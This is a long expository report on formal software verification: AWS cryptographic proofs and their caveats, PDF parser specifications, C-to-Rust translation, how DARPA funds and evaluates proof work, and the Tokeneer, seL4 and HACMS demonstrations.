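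AWS runs the proofs alongside its tests when someone proposes a change to the library. In 2021 a quick version of the proofs took about 25 minutes. Dodds reports that development teams generally allow less than an hour for automatic checks, and often less than 20 minutes. A failed proof blocks the release, and if it does so without a good reason, the team will probably switch the proof off.

Galois tries to prevent this by having the solver handle the lowest layer of each proof, the one closest to the code. Many small edits then need no new proof work, but others need a lot, either because the mathematics has changed or because solvers are sensitive to slight differences in a formula. Even so, by 2022 one SAW deployment had run for more than four years, through hundreds of code changes.

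The collection has grown since the first two algorithms. AWS (2024) put the SAW proofs at about 10,000 lines. Of these, 1,500 are for ECDSA, a digital-signature algorithm, and that proof ran in 11 minutes. AWS now does much of this work itself and has been building its own tool for code on Arm processors.

### Why any size costs nearly as much again

SAW analyses a loop one pass at a time, so the number of passes must be known in advance. For the 2021 proofs, the team therefore fixed the number of bytes to encrypt or hash. At each chosen length, the proof covers all possible contents. The chosen lengths exercised every branch in the code, so only the behaviour of the loops at other lengths remained unproven. The engineers inspected those loops by eye.

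Suppose a loop applies the masked choice to two arrays of n words, one position at a time. For n = 4, SAW can write out four copies of the formula. No fixed number of copies covers every n, so to prove the code for all lengths, an engineer must find an invariant, a statement that remains true after every pass. Here it would be "after i passes, the first i words of the output match the chosen array". The solver checks that this holds when i = 0 and that one more pass preserves it, so by induction it holds when i reaches n.

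In heavily optimised code, the invariant must also describe everything the loop keeps in memory and registers. Nobody had to state any of this for the fixed-length proof, which probably explains why Galois had to redo nearly all the work to remove the size limits. Galois itself mentions only technical reasons, and it describes the limits as key sizes, while the 2021 paper describes them as lengths of data.

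The stronger theorem relies on induction, which is sound only if every case rests on an earlier one and the chain of cases reaches a starting point. SAW does not check this condition for its loop proofs, so AWS lists it as an assumption.

### The list of caveats

Dodds recalls a page of 30 or 40 caveats that set out what the AWS-LC proofs really mean. A 2024 copy of the public list defines 25, and uses two more names without defining them. Five give an idea of the range:

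| Caveat | What it means |
|---|---|
| MemCorrect | AWS assumes that basic memory functions work correctly |
| NoInline | The proof assumes that the compiler keeps certain functions separate |
| ToolGap | Different tools cover neighbouring parts, and AWS assumes that their models agree |
| ECDSA_k_Valid | The proof assumes that the first random number drawn gives a valid signature |
| GcmADNotVerified | The AES-GCM proof does not cover additional data |

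Some of these assumptions exclude very rare events. ECDSA draws a random number for each signature and tries again if the number is unsuitable. SAW cannot establish that this loop will almost certainly end, so the engineers added the assumption that the first attempt succeeds. The proof therefore does not cover the code for a second attempt, but that code will hardly ever run.

The last row matters more. "Additional data" is information that AES-GCM protects from tampering but does not hide, such as the header of a network message. TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, uses AES-GCM this way. Someone who hears only that AES-GCM "is verified" would naturally assume that the proof covers its most familiar use.

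A condition agreed at the start of a job can be relaxed later. The team had wanted to leave the source code unchanged, but by 2024 AWS was marking 17 functions NoInline before the proofs ran, so that the compiler would not merge them into their callers. This small change shouldn't alter what the functions compute, but it means the proved code is no longer identical to the code that customers build.

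The supplier and client also negotiate over caveats. Dodds found that a few difficult steps account for most of the cost of a proof, and the engineers can sometimes skip one if the client accepts the resulting limitation. The worst case for Galois is telling a client that the work is finished and hearing that one caveat must still be removed. If both sides agree on a detailed list of caveats beforehand, they can tell when the job is done.

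Caveats can get lost as a result is passed along, even when they are written down. In the typical case Galois describes, its engineers give the client's engineers technical results with technical caveats. The client's engineers simplify both for the chief technology officer, who passes on only the results. The publicity team then announces that the system has no bugs. Each person has given a reasonable explanation to someone less technical, and nobody has lied. A few months later, someone finds a bug that the proof didn't cover, and the client blames the supplier.

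Galois describes this as a pattern and names no client, so its account doesn't show how often this happens. Bhargavan (2026), whose firm Cryspen is another supplier, writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that verifiers must resist the temptation to oversimplify to reach a larger audience, and that Cryspen had begun rewriting its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely.

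Even the full list can go out of date. In a later copy of its page, AWS has hidden the entries for ECDSA, two other elliptic-curve operations and the key-derivation function HKDF, without giving a reason. A buyer who depends on one of these would need to ask whether its proof still runs.

### PDF: when there is no settled specification

AES was a good subject for verification because everybody agrees on what it should compute. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* lists five traits of a useful formal specification: it is mathematically clean, it is easy to reason about, it has a clear boundary, users and designers agree on it, and it changes little as the system evolves. Cryptography, compilers, parsers and small kernels often have such specifications. According to the article, most other software does not, and for much of it, with PDF as one example, nobody could write a precise and coherent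 specification.

Galois' engineers tried to restate the official PDF standard in a formal language for SafeDocs, a DARPA programme on the security of electronic documents. The standard is about 1,000 pages of English, and some 60 viewers implement it. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes what happened.

A PDF page can contain small pictures called inline images. The file describes each one with a list of named values, and the names may be full or abbreviated, such as "Width" or "W". An engineer writing the formal definition wanted to treat each pair of names as one to avoid repetition. This led the team to ask what a viewer should do when a list contains both names with different values. The standard had left this undefined since its first version in 1993.

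The team then built a test file with eight pictures, two that used only one style of name and six that contained conflicts. In a viewer that always preferred the abbreviation, all eight would have looked the same. The file looked different across six prominent viewers, and viewers were inconsistent from one picture to the next. Two people could therefore open the same contract and see different images. An attacker could also design a file that a security scanner reads one way and the victim's viewer another.

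The PDF Association, the industry body that maintains the format, considered several repairs, including banning files with both names and using whichever value came last. It decided that the abbreviation takes precedence. Galois' *Building DaeDaLus and ICARUS* reported that about a year of work had uncovered seven previously unknown problems that the association planned to fix. DARPA later put $1.3 million into a machine-readable version of the standard.

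The engineers did make parts of an ambiguous standard precise, which is a good result for formalisation and counts against the strongest reading of the Galois article. But files in circulation don't always follow the standard. Every PDF object should end with the word "endobj", but *Blind Spots* (2023) found that the viewer MuPDF sometimes checks only the first letter and so accepts "eXXXXX". Some viewers are deliberately lenient because their users want damaged files to open. A strict parser would be correct under the standard to reject such a file, but a person who needs to read it would consider the rejection wrong.

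That is why Galois's formal definition could not settle which disagreements between real parsers were bugs. The PDF Association's *SafeDocs latest research into securing PDF* also describes changes to PDF 2.0 that brought the standard into line with existing practice, the "de-facto specification". When a specification is revised to match existing programs, a proof that a program meets it is worth less than it was for AES.

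### Daedalus and verified parsers

Galois developed a formal language called Daedalus for this work. An engineer describes a format by combining small parsers, such as those for a number or a name, into larger ones. Traditional grammar tools cannot handle many practical formats, because one part of a file may determine the structure of another. A number near the beginning may give the count of records that follow, and a PDF reader has to jump around the file instead of reading from start to finish. Daedalus can describe both kinds of format. It generates a parser in C++ or Haskell from the description, so the definition and the program cannot diverge as they do when a programmer works from a printed standard.

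The team added tools for checking the description itself. Talos generates sample files from a description so that experts can see what it allows. The Format Analysis Workbench runs many existing parsers over a large collection of files and shows where the parsers disagree.

Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues, in *Daedalus*, report descriptions of 20 formats, including PDF and NITF, a military image format. They also built a reference PDF parser with the PDF Association. When a red team attacked several PDF parsers, theirs was the only one in which it found no defects. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a test, and the tool's own developers reported it. Daedalus generates parsers that are memory-safe by design, which is a weaker guarantee than a machine-checked proof that they accept exactly the files in the definition.

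EverParse provides such a proof. It is a library in F*, a programming language with a built-in prover, and it generates C code from a format description. According to *3DGen* (2024), the code is guaranteed to be memory-safe, avoid undefined behaviour and parse exactly the format described. The description can still be wrong. One TCP option announces the largest segment that a computer will accept, as a 16-bit number with the more significant byte first. An engineer who writes `UINT16` in the description gets the opposite byte order. A limit of 1,460 bytes (05B4 in hexadecimal) would then be read as B405, or 46,085. The proof would still hold, because the parser would match the description. Checking that the parser can read back what its companion program writes would not reveal the mistake, because a companion built from the same description would also reverse the bytes.

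### Translating C into Rust

A client with old C code may have no specification beyond the code itself. Galois notes that, for a legacy system, any change in behaviour can count as a departure from the specification. A translated program should therefore do what the old one did, but be written in a language that rules out a class of dangerous errors.

That language is usually Rust. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use the memory after the owner has released it. The program also checks array positions as it runs. Rust's checker enforces a specification that Galois sums up as "this program will not generate memory errors", and the programmer does not have to write a proof.

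If the midpoint calculation (a + b)/2 is written in Rust with 32-bit signed integers, the sum still overflows when a = b = 2^30. Depending on how the developer built the program, it either stops there or continues with the sum wrapped round to a negative number. If it continues and uses the result as a list position, Rust's bounds check stops it. A C program might instead read or overwrite unrelated memory, which an attacker could exploit. Rust therefore leaves the bug in place but turns a possible break-in into a crash, which may be no better in a flight controller.

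Many errors don't involve memory. If a programmer swaps a and b in the masked choice, the code is still safe Rust, but it always selects the wrong value. Memory safety also doesn't prevent timing leaks or deadlocks.

Programmers can also opt out of the guarantee by marking code as "unsafe", which lets them use raw pointers that the compiler does not track. C2Rust, Galois's translation tool, relies heavily on unsafe code because C leaves out information that safe Rust requires. The C declaration `int *p` indicates that p points to an integer, but not whether more integers follow, how many there are, which function must release the memory or whether other code may change it in the meantime. Rust has a different type for nearly every combination of these properties. C2Rust can translate the pointer faithfully without knowing any of them, but the result is about as dangerous as the original.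 To make it safe, an engineer or a more capable tool must work out the missing information from the rest of the program.

DARPA announced TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, in 2024 to automate that harder step. It aims to produce the kind of Rust a skilled developer would write, with few unsafe sections. Evaluating such a translator requires measuring both how much of the output remains unsafe and whether the new program still behaves like the old one, because it is easy to do well on one at the expense of the other. C2Rust's direct translation does well on behaviour and badly on safety, while a program that does nothing would contain no unsafe code but would not behave like the original.

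Developers mostly check behaviour by running the old program's tests on the new one, which can miss differences on untested inputs. SAW's method of comparing code with Cryptol could in principle be used to compare a C function with its Rust replacement, and would cover every input within its bounds. Where the C program's behaviour is undefined, as with signed overflow, there is nothing definite to preserve, so somebody who understands what the software is for has to decide what the Rust version should do.

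## How governments commission, pay for and check the work

DARPA pays for formal-methods research through programmes such as SafeDocs and TRACTOR. It designs each programme and sets its end date, and outside organisations, which it calls performers, carry out the work.

### Inside a DARPA programme

Each DARPA programme depends heavily on its programme manager. According to *What is a Program Manager?*, DARPA appoints managers for two years and may extend the term to four. Candidates apply with a preliminary proposal for a new programme. If DARPA accepts the proposal, the manager sets the goals and milestones and oversees the teams doing the work.

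A short term encourages managers to move quickly, but proof research can outlast it. HigherGov's *Pipelined Reasoning Of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS)* shows that DARPA invited proposals for the programme on 29 March 2023 and planned phases of 12, 18 and 12 months. In March 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory gave Galois a $21.8 million contract for proof-engineering tools. The official text, reprinted in EnvZone's *Galois Inc. Wins $21.8M Contract for Advanced Proof Engineering Tools* (2024), does not name PROVERS, but the subject matches and the contract runs for 42 months, the same as the three phases combined, ending in September 2027. If it is a PROVERS contract, the programme will finish four and a half years after DARPA invited proposals, by which time a manager who was there at the start and serves the normal maximum will have left.

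DARPA invites proposals through broad agency announcements, which describe a research problem and leave the solution open. DARPA (2023) tells its staff to use them only for research that advances the state of the art, and only when they can expect proposals with different technical approaches. An agency that needs a specific system must use another kind of solicitation. Broad agency announcements suit proof research well because working out exactly which theorem to prove is much of the work.

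Bidders have at least 45 days to respond. DARPA often holds a Proposers Day, where the manager explains the problem and bidders look for partners. The manager may keep talking to bidders until proposals arrive, but must give them all the same information and may not share a competitor's ideas. Reviewers then judge each proposal on scientific and technical merit, relevance to DARPA's mission and whether the cost is realistic.

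The announcement usually divides the work into technical areas. DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023), a set of answers to prospective bidders, explains how the jobs in PROVERS fit together:

- Tool teams build software that helps engineers write proofs and repair them after a change.
- Platform teams supply a real system to verify, and change its requirements during the programme.
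- A red team attacks each system before and after the tool teams have worked on it.
- Sandia National Laboratories measures the results and keeps the evidence.

DARPA pairs each tool team with a platform team. In the first phase, formal-methods experts may demonstrate the tools without restriction, but by the third, developers with no such training must do it. DARPA planned about eight changes of requirements over the three phases, to measure how many lines of proof people would have to repair by hand. It took encouragement from AWS, where over one year automatic repair had handled 953 of 956 changes to s2n, the cryptographic library that Galois helped to verify. That result comes from a single library, though, and experts had designed its proofs to survive small edits.

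Phases let DARPA stop or redirect a performer partway through a project. The contract usually prices later phases as options, which the government may buy but doesn't have to. A Galois contract recorded in SAM Daily's *Cyber-Assured Plug-Ins (CAP)* (2018) had a first phase worth $500,523, with further work listed as an option. Contracts can also grow. AFCEA's *Galois Supporting DARPA's SSITH Program* reports that DARPA added $9.9 million to a $6.6 million Galois contract under SSITH, a programme on secure hardware.

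A government may hire several contractors to work on the same problem. Galois and Northrop Grumman both had SafeDocs contracts, and Keller's *Peraton Labs, Vanderbilt, and Galois to ensure trusted computing software* names three contractors on a later programme, COOP. Contractors compete hardest before the award. In PROVERS, DARPA encouraged rival tool teams to collaborate once it had chosen them.

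One organisation can also have more than one role. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) describes a PROVERS team led by Collins Aerospace. Collins develops tools and supplies a platform, the mission computer for a small tube-launched aircraft. DARPA had told bidders that combining these two roles was not a conflict of interest. The arrangement gives the tool builders a likely first customer and access to engineers who know the product. It also gives the company a stake in both the tool and the system used to show that the tool works.

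### Who pays when a proof runs late

Most of the Galois contracts with published terms are cost-plus-fixed-fee, meaning the government reimburses allowable costs and adds a fee agreed at the start. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.306 Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* (2026) recommends this type of contract for work that would otherwise be too risky for a contractor, but warns that it gives "only a minimum incentive to control costs".

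Suppose a firm with a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract expects a proof to cost $10 million and negotiates a fee of $700,000. Halfway through, the engineers find that a loop invariant is too weak, and redoing the work brings the cost to $12 million. If the government agrees to cover the extra, it pays $12.7 million. The firm still earns $700,000, but its fee falls from 7% of its costs to just under 6%. Under a fixed price of $10.7 million, the firm would have lost $1.3 million. If the proof had instead cost only $8 million, the firm would have made a profit of $2.7 million under the fixed price, while under cost-plus-fixed-fee the government would have kept the saving.

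The government therefore carries most of the financial risk. This is reasonable for proof work, because even experienced suppliers find the cost hard to predict, as Galois did when it removed the size limits from the AWS proofs. At a fixed price, a firm of its size would have had to add a large margin or risk a serious loss.

The government need not pay more than the estimated cost unless it agrees to raise the estimate, and the firm need not continue without that agreement. Either side can end up with an unfinished proof, which may be worth little. If engineers have verified nine of a program's ten functions, the tenth can still overwrite memory that the others rely on.

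The firm's obligation depends on the form of the contract. The Code of Federal Regulations (2006) distinguishes a completion form, which names a definite goal and an end product, from a term form, which buys an agreed amount of effort over a stated period. Under a term contract, a firm that has put in the hours has done what it promised, even if the theorem remains unproved. Defense Daily reports that Galois received an $8.6 million completion contract for software to find unknown vulnerabilities. The end product of a completion contract can be a research report, so a buyer who wants a finished proof has to name it in the contract.

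The regulations also advise against using cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts to develop a major system once the government knows the system is feasible and has set firm goals. A verification firm and the prime contractor whose software it checks may therefore have quite different incentives.

### What the award notices show

The US Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, publishes its larger contracts every day. Its notices give the value of an award, the number of offers and the money committed at the start. Four Galois contracts show how these vary:

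| Contract | Value | Share committed at award | Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools to find vulnerabilities (2019 funds) | $8.6 million | 15% | 50 |
| SafeDocs (May 2019) | $16.5 million | 14% | 23 |
| Proof-engineering tools (March 2024) | $21.8 million | 14% | 23 |
| COOP (October 2024) | $12.6 million | 53% | 8 |

The figures for SafeDocs and COOP come from the Department of War's *Contracts For May. 22, 2019* (2019) and *Contracts For Oct. 16, 2024* (2024), respectively. In three of the four cases, the government at first committed only about a seventh of the headline value, so that value is closer to a ceiling than to a payment. The number of offers is also a poor guide to a bidder's chances, because one announcement can cover several technical areas and lead to several awards.

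Software proofs usually assume that the processor behaves as modelled. The COOP programme (Continuous-correctness On Opaque Processors) addresses that assumption. The teams working on it want to use side channels, the physical signs of a running program, to detect when the hardware has made the program go wrong. The programme also requires a way to correct the error, which side channels alone cannot provide. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers pick Galois for military trusted computing hardware and software design* (2024) describes a first phase in simulation and a second on real hardware.

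The full value of the COOP contract is harder to establish. HigherGov's *HR001125C0300*, a commercial record built from government data, first listed a potential value of $26.4 million, with work possible until October 2027. That fits an initial phase of 18 months and an option of equal length. By September 2025 the record listed a potential value of $52.8 million, exactly double. It also listed a current award of $25.2 million, double the official figure, although the government had committed $12.6 million. Because both amounts are exact doubles, a data-entry error seems more likely than a bigger contract. The last possible end date in the record also changed from October 2027 to April 2026, when the initial work was due to finish. DARPA may have decided against the second phase under this contract, but the record does not include a reason for the change.

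BAE's share of PROVERS is smaller. BAE Systems (2024) announced in December that its FAST Labs had won $6 million to supply a military system for the trials and tell tool developers what its engineers needed. The company is the only source for this figure. The Pentagon's daily list covers contracts of $7.5 million and above, as the heading of ClearanceJobs' *DEFENSE CONTRACTS VALUED AT $7.5 MILLION AND ABOVE* indicates, so an award this size would not normally appear in it.

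### Smaller awards, seed money and prizes

Programme contracts suit organisations that can assemble a team and wait months for a decision. Other arrangements reach different people or answer narrower questions.

US agencies set aside part of their research budgets for small companies under the Small Business Innovation Research scheme. The first award typically pays for a feasibility study, and a larger second one pays for a prototype. Bigger programmes can then use the results. According to Cofer, DornerWorks, an engineering company on the Collins team, based its demonstration platform for PROVERS on Army small-business work. The platform runs drone software on seL4, and outsiders can study it because it is unrestricted. Galois also counts as a small business, but it won COOP in open competition.

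DARPA uses short exploratory projects to test an idea before it commits to a full programme. If one fails, DARPA has lost a modest sum and has a better idea of what to ask for next. PROVERS grew out of one such project, PEARLS, which, according to DARPA's *PROVERS*, showed that machine learning could help to generate and maintain proofs. Galois took part in PEARLS with REVERSER, a project intended to make proofs about cryptographic code cheaper and more automatic.

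The Resilient Software Systems Accelerator, which DARPA announced in June 2025, gives defence companies seed funding to work with a tool developer, apply the tools to their own products, and measure both the effect and the effort of fitting them in. This addresses the problem Richards described, in which a contractor bears the cost of changing its methods while the government gets most of the benefit. The programme's value depends on whether DARPA publishes the failures. A company that volunteers, receives a subsidy and has expert help is also likely to get better results than one that later buys the tools on its own. The announcement, DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Colloquium convenes 300+ leaders from government, Defense Department, academia* (2025), gave no funding amounts and named no recipients.

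In a prize contest, most of the money depends on results. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025, asked teams to build systems that find and repair bugs in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted bugs in real programs so that they knew which ones the systems should find. A system scored by producing an input that triggered a bug, and scored more for a patch that removed the bug and left the program working. Together the seven finalists found 54 planted bugs, patched 43 of them, and found 18 others that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million. DARPA had already paid each finalist $2 million after the semi-final, so the contestants did not carry all the risk.

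The midpoint bug shows how such a contest differs from buying a proof. A contestant could submit a = b = 2^30 as the input that breaks (a + b)/2, and a + (b − a)/2 as the patch. The judges would rerun the bad input and the program's tests. A worse patch that returned the right answer for that pair but kept the old formula for all others would also pass if the remaining tests used small numbers. Nobody could prove, however, that its midpoint m always satisfies a ≤ m ≤ b. But nobody has to write a specification before a contest, and the systems can search large programs that no client would pay to verify. For a government with millions of lines of old code, paying for repaired bugs is probably the better first purchase, although the government still won't know how many bugs remain.

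### Britain and Australia

The British state has often regulated software and left someone else to pay for verifying it, as it did at the Sizewell B reactor. This creates demand for verification without a research budget, but the regulator can impose the requirement after the code is written.

Britain now also funds research directly through ARIA, its Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA funds Metron, a set of realistic tests for AI systems that verify software, which Galois is developing with Kestrel Institute and the software company Kry10. The tests are meant to measure how well these systems work before anyone relies on them. Galois thinks existing benchmarks depend too much on textbook examples and pass-or-fail scores.

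Australia took a third approach by employing the experts. By 2021 the Trustworthy Systems group, which had built seL4, belonged to CSIRO, the country's main public research organisation. That May, CSIRO ended its support for the group because it regarded seL4 as mature technology and was moving money towards AI. Afterwards, the group moved to the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and Proofcraft was founded.

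CSIRO had a point, since seL4 was open-source and had users abroad and its own foundation. The existing proofs remained valid when the funding ended, but a proof covers one version of a program on the processors it was written for, and few people could extend the proofs. By 2024, PROVERS, an American defence programme, was paying both successors of the group that Australia had stopped supporting, Proofcraft and UNSW. Cofer's slides describe some of the remaining work. Proofcraft is to make the seL4 proofs less dependent on experts by separating the parts that hold on any processor from those that don't, and to verify a major newer version of the kernel. UNSW is building an operating system on top of seL4 and verifying its components.

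The work survived because another government wanted it, which is good evidence of its value. But Australia was lucky, since it had no assurance that the engineers would stay in the field. An agency that relies on verified software needs to budget for the people who maintain the proofs, even after it considers the research finished.

### Who judges the specification

Anyone with the code, the proof and the right tools can rerun a machine-checked proof, but in defence work few people may have all three. DARPA required the PROVERS systems to be open in the first phase but allowed platform teams to move to classified ones later. Outsiders can examine the Collins team's drone software but not the team's restricted mission computer, which matters more to the military.

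Zero-knowledge proofs may partly help outsiders check secret code. They let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the details behind it. Galois won a $12.8 million contract to work on them under SIEVE, another DARPA programme, whose aim HigherGov records as using such proofs to verify military capabilities. In principle, a contractor could use the method to show that secret code has passed a proof checker, but the outsider would still have to see the specification to know what the result meant.

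DARPA's 2023 plans for PROVERS did not clearly assign anyone to judge the specifications, which is a separate job from rerunning the proofs. The teams were to propose the properties to be proved, because each system needs different ones. One bidder asked whether the red team would examine the requirements being verified as well as look for vulnerabilities. DARPA replied that the red team would concentrate on the security of the system, and it expected to give the team two to four weeks for each assessment. Sandia's stated job was to measure results, including how hard the tools were to use, and the platform teams were to generate the usability data. The programme manager or Sandia may well have questioned particular specifications since then.

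A weak specification could pass all of these checks. Suppose a team proves that its midpoint function satisfies a ≤ m ≤ b, but the function always returns a. Rerunning the proof would confirm the result. The red team would find no memory error, and would notice the resulting slow search only if an attacker could use it to stall the system. An evaluator counting proved properties would count this one. To catch the problem, someone would have to check the specification against the function's purpose. DARPA said it preferred richer properties to those that tools can already check at scale, which gives teams a reason to prove stronger ones. But its measure of how many proof lines need manual repair favors weak properties, which tend to survive changes more easily.

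The evaluators are independent in some respects. DARPA barred Sandia from working as a performer at any level of PROVERS, so it cannot profit from the tools it assesses. Sandia still has a tie to the industry, because a Honeywell subsidiary runs it for the US Department of Energy (Sutton 2018, *Assessment Foundations for DARPA's CASE*), and Honeywell competes with Collins in aircraft electronics. Nothing suggests that this has affected an evaluation. The red team is independent in a different way, because it succeeds by finding flaws in the performers' work, although DARPA pays it too.

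The field is so small that the same organisations keep meeting. Collins also worked on CASE, the earlier DARPA programme on designing secure systems that Sutton's slides cover, and before that on HACMS, which applied formal methods to military vehicles. This familiarity helps, because an evaluator who has seen a tool fail knows where to look. But if the US has fewer than 1,000 proof engineers, as Dodds guessed, a government that wants a second opinion on a specification will often have to ask a competitor or former colleague of the people who wrote it.

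The small number of buyers adds to the problem. Government Contracts Won's *GALOIS, INC* puts the firm's defence contracts from 2000 to 2020 at $164.4 million. A firm that depends on a few buyers has an obvious reason not to tell a programme manager that the property they agreed to verify is not the one that matters. The manager has at most four years to show results and may not want to hear it. These incentives don't prove that anyone has kept quiet. A firm that oversells its results also risks losing a client it cannot easily replace, but only if the client eventually finds out.

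Public accounts rarely help in checking the work, because much of the press coverage originates with the funder. At the meeting where DARPA announced the Accelerator, the agency's deputy director, Rob McHenry, said that "today is the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era". In its report of the event, DARPA also claimed that its tools had "proven impact in reducing cyber risks" at users such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but gave no measurements. Daigle's article, published the same day, repeated McHenry's line and quoted no critic, though she told readers that part of it relied on DARPA's account. The Military & Aerospace Electronics article on COOP went further, stating two weeks after the contract award that COOP "will guarantee software correctness on any digital processor", when this was only the goal.

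AWS publishes a list of caveats beside its proofs, and DARPA could require all its contractors to do the same for unclassified work. For a classified system, a reviewer with a security clearance who is not on the team would have to read the specification, and the contract would have to pay for the reviewer's time.

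## What government demonstrations have shown

The NSA commissioned Tokeneer, an experimental entry system, from Praxis and eventually agreed to release the specification, designs, code and proofs. Jones and Thomas explain that anyone could then try other tools on the code and look for defects that Praxis and the agency had missed. The project is small and more than twenty years old, though its age has given people time to find mistakes.

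### Tokeneer

Tokeneer controls entry to a room of secure workstations. A visitor presents a smart card that carries an identity certificate, fingerprint data and a record of the visitor's privileges. The entry station checks that known authorities signed the certificates and compares the stored fingerprint with a fresh scan. If both checks pass, it adds a short-lived certificate to the card for the workstations to check later and unlocks the door.

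The NSA had built the original system itself. It asked Praxis to redevelop the entry station to level 5 of 7 under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, and to measure the cost. Praxis wrote a specification of about 100 pages in Z, the notation IBM had used for CICS, and refined it into a more detailed design. The engineers then coded the security-critical core in SPARK. They proved that it had no run-time errors, such as writing outside an array, and that it met some of the required security properties. They used ordinary Ada, without proofs, for the software connecting the core to its devices.

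Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006), in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software*, give separate figures for the two parts:

| | Core | Support software |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 9,939 | 3,697 |
| Lines per day while coding | 203 | 182 |
| Lines per day overall | 38 | 88 |

Three people did the work part-time, in 260 person-days. The overall figure for the core understates productivity a little, because it divides the core's lines by all 260 days, including about 42 spent on the support software. Without those days, the core comes to about 46 lines a day, roughly half the rate for the unproved code. But the 260 days also exclude the work of SPRE, an outside firm that built the test environment and tested the result. Praxis spent only 4% of its effort on system testing, when 25% was more normal for its projects.

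SPRE simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks, including rare events such as the change from summer to winter time. The results gave 90% confidence that the core's reliability exceeded 0.9999 in the scenarios tested. A review board judged only two failures to be within the experiment's scope, and both were omissions from the user manual. The test ran each operation about as often as ordinary users would. That is the right way to estimate reliability in daily use, but it provides little evidence of how the core would withstand an attacker, who would look for rare cases.

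In 2006 Barnes and colleagues reported no defects since delivery, but Barnes (2011), in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*, acknowledges five in the core, or about one per 2,000 lines. Two were harmless in the code as it stood, and three could have made the system insecure. Praxis could have caught one of those three by proving the remaining security properties, and another by studying which lines its tests had run. Later versions of the proof tools would have caught the third.

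Reviewers found the most serious errors in the support software, which the same engineers had written without formal methods. This is the closest any of these projects came to a controlled comparison, and it favours formal methods. The comparison is imperfect because the two parts did different jobs and the engineers knew that the core was the subject of the study.

*A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008) gives a verdict of "not impressed" after examining a small part of the code. The program spells out its log-file names one by one, 17 times in all, and such repetition inflates any count of lines per day.

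The specification had gaps too. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) describes a new version of the specification in the proof assistant Isabelle, with 60 state variables and 38 top-level operations. The researchers proved three security properties for which Praxis had given only semi-formal arguments. The proofs required a few invariants (facts that every operation must preserve) that the original specification lacked. Praxis had reviewed that specification with a customer who employed a Z expert, but they had not caught the omissions.

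AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) reports that the company has moved Tokeneer to a newer version of SPARK. The original project simulated the fingerprint reader, the door and the cryptography, so it gave the NSA no evidence about how the station would behave with the real components.

### seL4

The Tokeneer proofs are useful only to someone who wants that entry station, but a proof about an operating-system kernel helps everyone who runs software on it, because the kernel controls which memory and devices each program can reach. This is the main reason seL4 is used in one DARPA programme after another.

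seL4's central proof shows that the kernel's C code correctly implements an abstract specification. Further proofs establish integrity, confidentiality and availability, which roughly mean that a program in one partition cannot change another partition's data, read it or take away that partition's resources unless the system's designers gave it permission. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* adds that seL4 comes with verified software for setting up the partitions when the machine starts.

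Suppose a drone runs its camera software in one partition and its flight controller in another. The designers let the camera software write to a shared area of memory and let the flight controller read it. An attacker who takes over the camera software still cannot access the flight controller's own memory, whatever instructions he runs, but he can write anything to the shared area. If the flight controller treats a number there as a steering command, he can steer the drone without breaking any rule the kernel enforces. The designers therefore have to set the permissions correctly, and the flight controller has to check the data it reads from the shared area.

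The proofs' assumption about hardware devices matters here too, because a camera with direct access to memory could bypass the kernel.

seL4 runs on Arm, x86-64 and RISC-V processors, but the proofs don't carry over automatically from one to another. In 2024, Cofer described Proofcraft's plan to prove a general result once and then have a tool check whether each new platform meets its conditions. A buyer therefore needs to know which proofs hold for the exact board and kernel version in the product.

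The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, a far slower pace than on the Tokeneer core, where Praxis averaged 38 lines a day, including the time spent writing the specification and the code. The pace differed mostly because the seL4 team proved more. It proved that the whole C program implements its specification, whereas Praxis ruled out run-time errors and established selected properties. A government could hardly afford a proof like seL4's for every program it uses. If isolation is what it needs, it can pay once for a verified kernel that keeps unverified programs apart.

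### HACMS: the quadcopter and the helicopter

DARPA tested formal methods on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It began with a hobbyist's quadcopter whose off-the-shelf software was not partitioned, so an attacker who broke into any part could reach the rest. At first, the red team could take over the drone remotely. A blue team of formal-methods researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code and divided the mission computer's software into partitions. The red team attacked again and failed. Later, hackers at the DEF CON security conference also failed to break into the drone in a public challenge.

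The next vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a crew. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack it. The red team quickly got into one of its computers and from there reached the flight-control computer.

The blue team rebuilt the helicopter's software along the same lines as the quadcopter's, and DARPA gave the red team six weeks to break in. When the attackers failed, DARPA let them start inside the partition that ran the camera, which the helicopter did not need to fly. They could not get out of it or disturb anything else. The blue team then repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board. The attackers again stayed confined to the camera partition, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

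The proofs covered only part of the helicopter. The strongest concerned isolation. If seL4's assumptions held on that computer and the engineers had set the permissions correctly, no program in the camera partition could have reached the flight controls except through a channel the designers had allowed. DARPA also reports that researchers formally verified parsers, which addresses the weakness in the shared-memory example, where the kernel permits a message that the receiver should reject.

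It is much less clear what anyone proved about the rest of the 80,000 lines. At seL4's rate, a full correctness proof for that much code would have taken about 184 person-years. DARPA says the team rewrote the code "with formal methods", a phrase that also covers languages and code generators that only rule out certain errors. Most of the new code probably had these weaker guarantees. The team did not rewrite the other 20,000 lines.

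Tests are the evidence for everything else, including the failure of the attacks from outside, the behaviour of the whole helicopter in flight and the pilots' opinion of how it handled.

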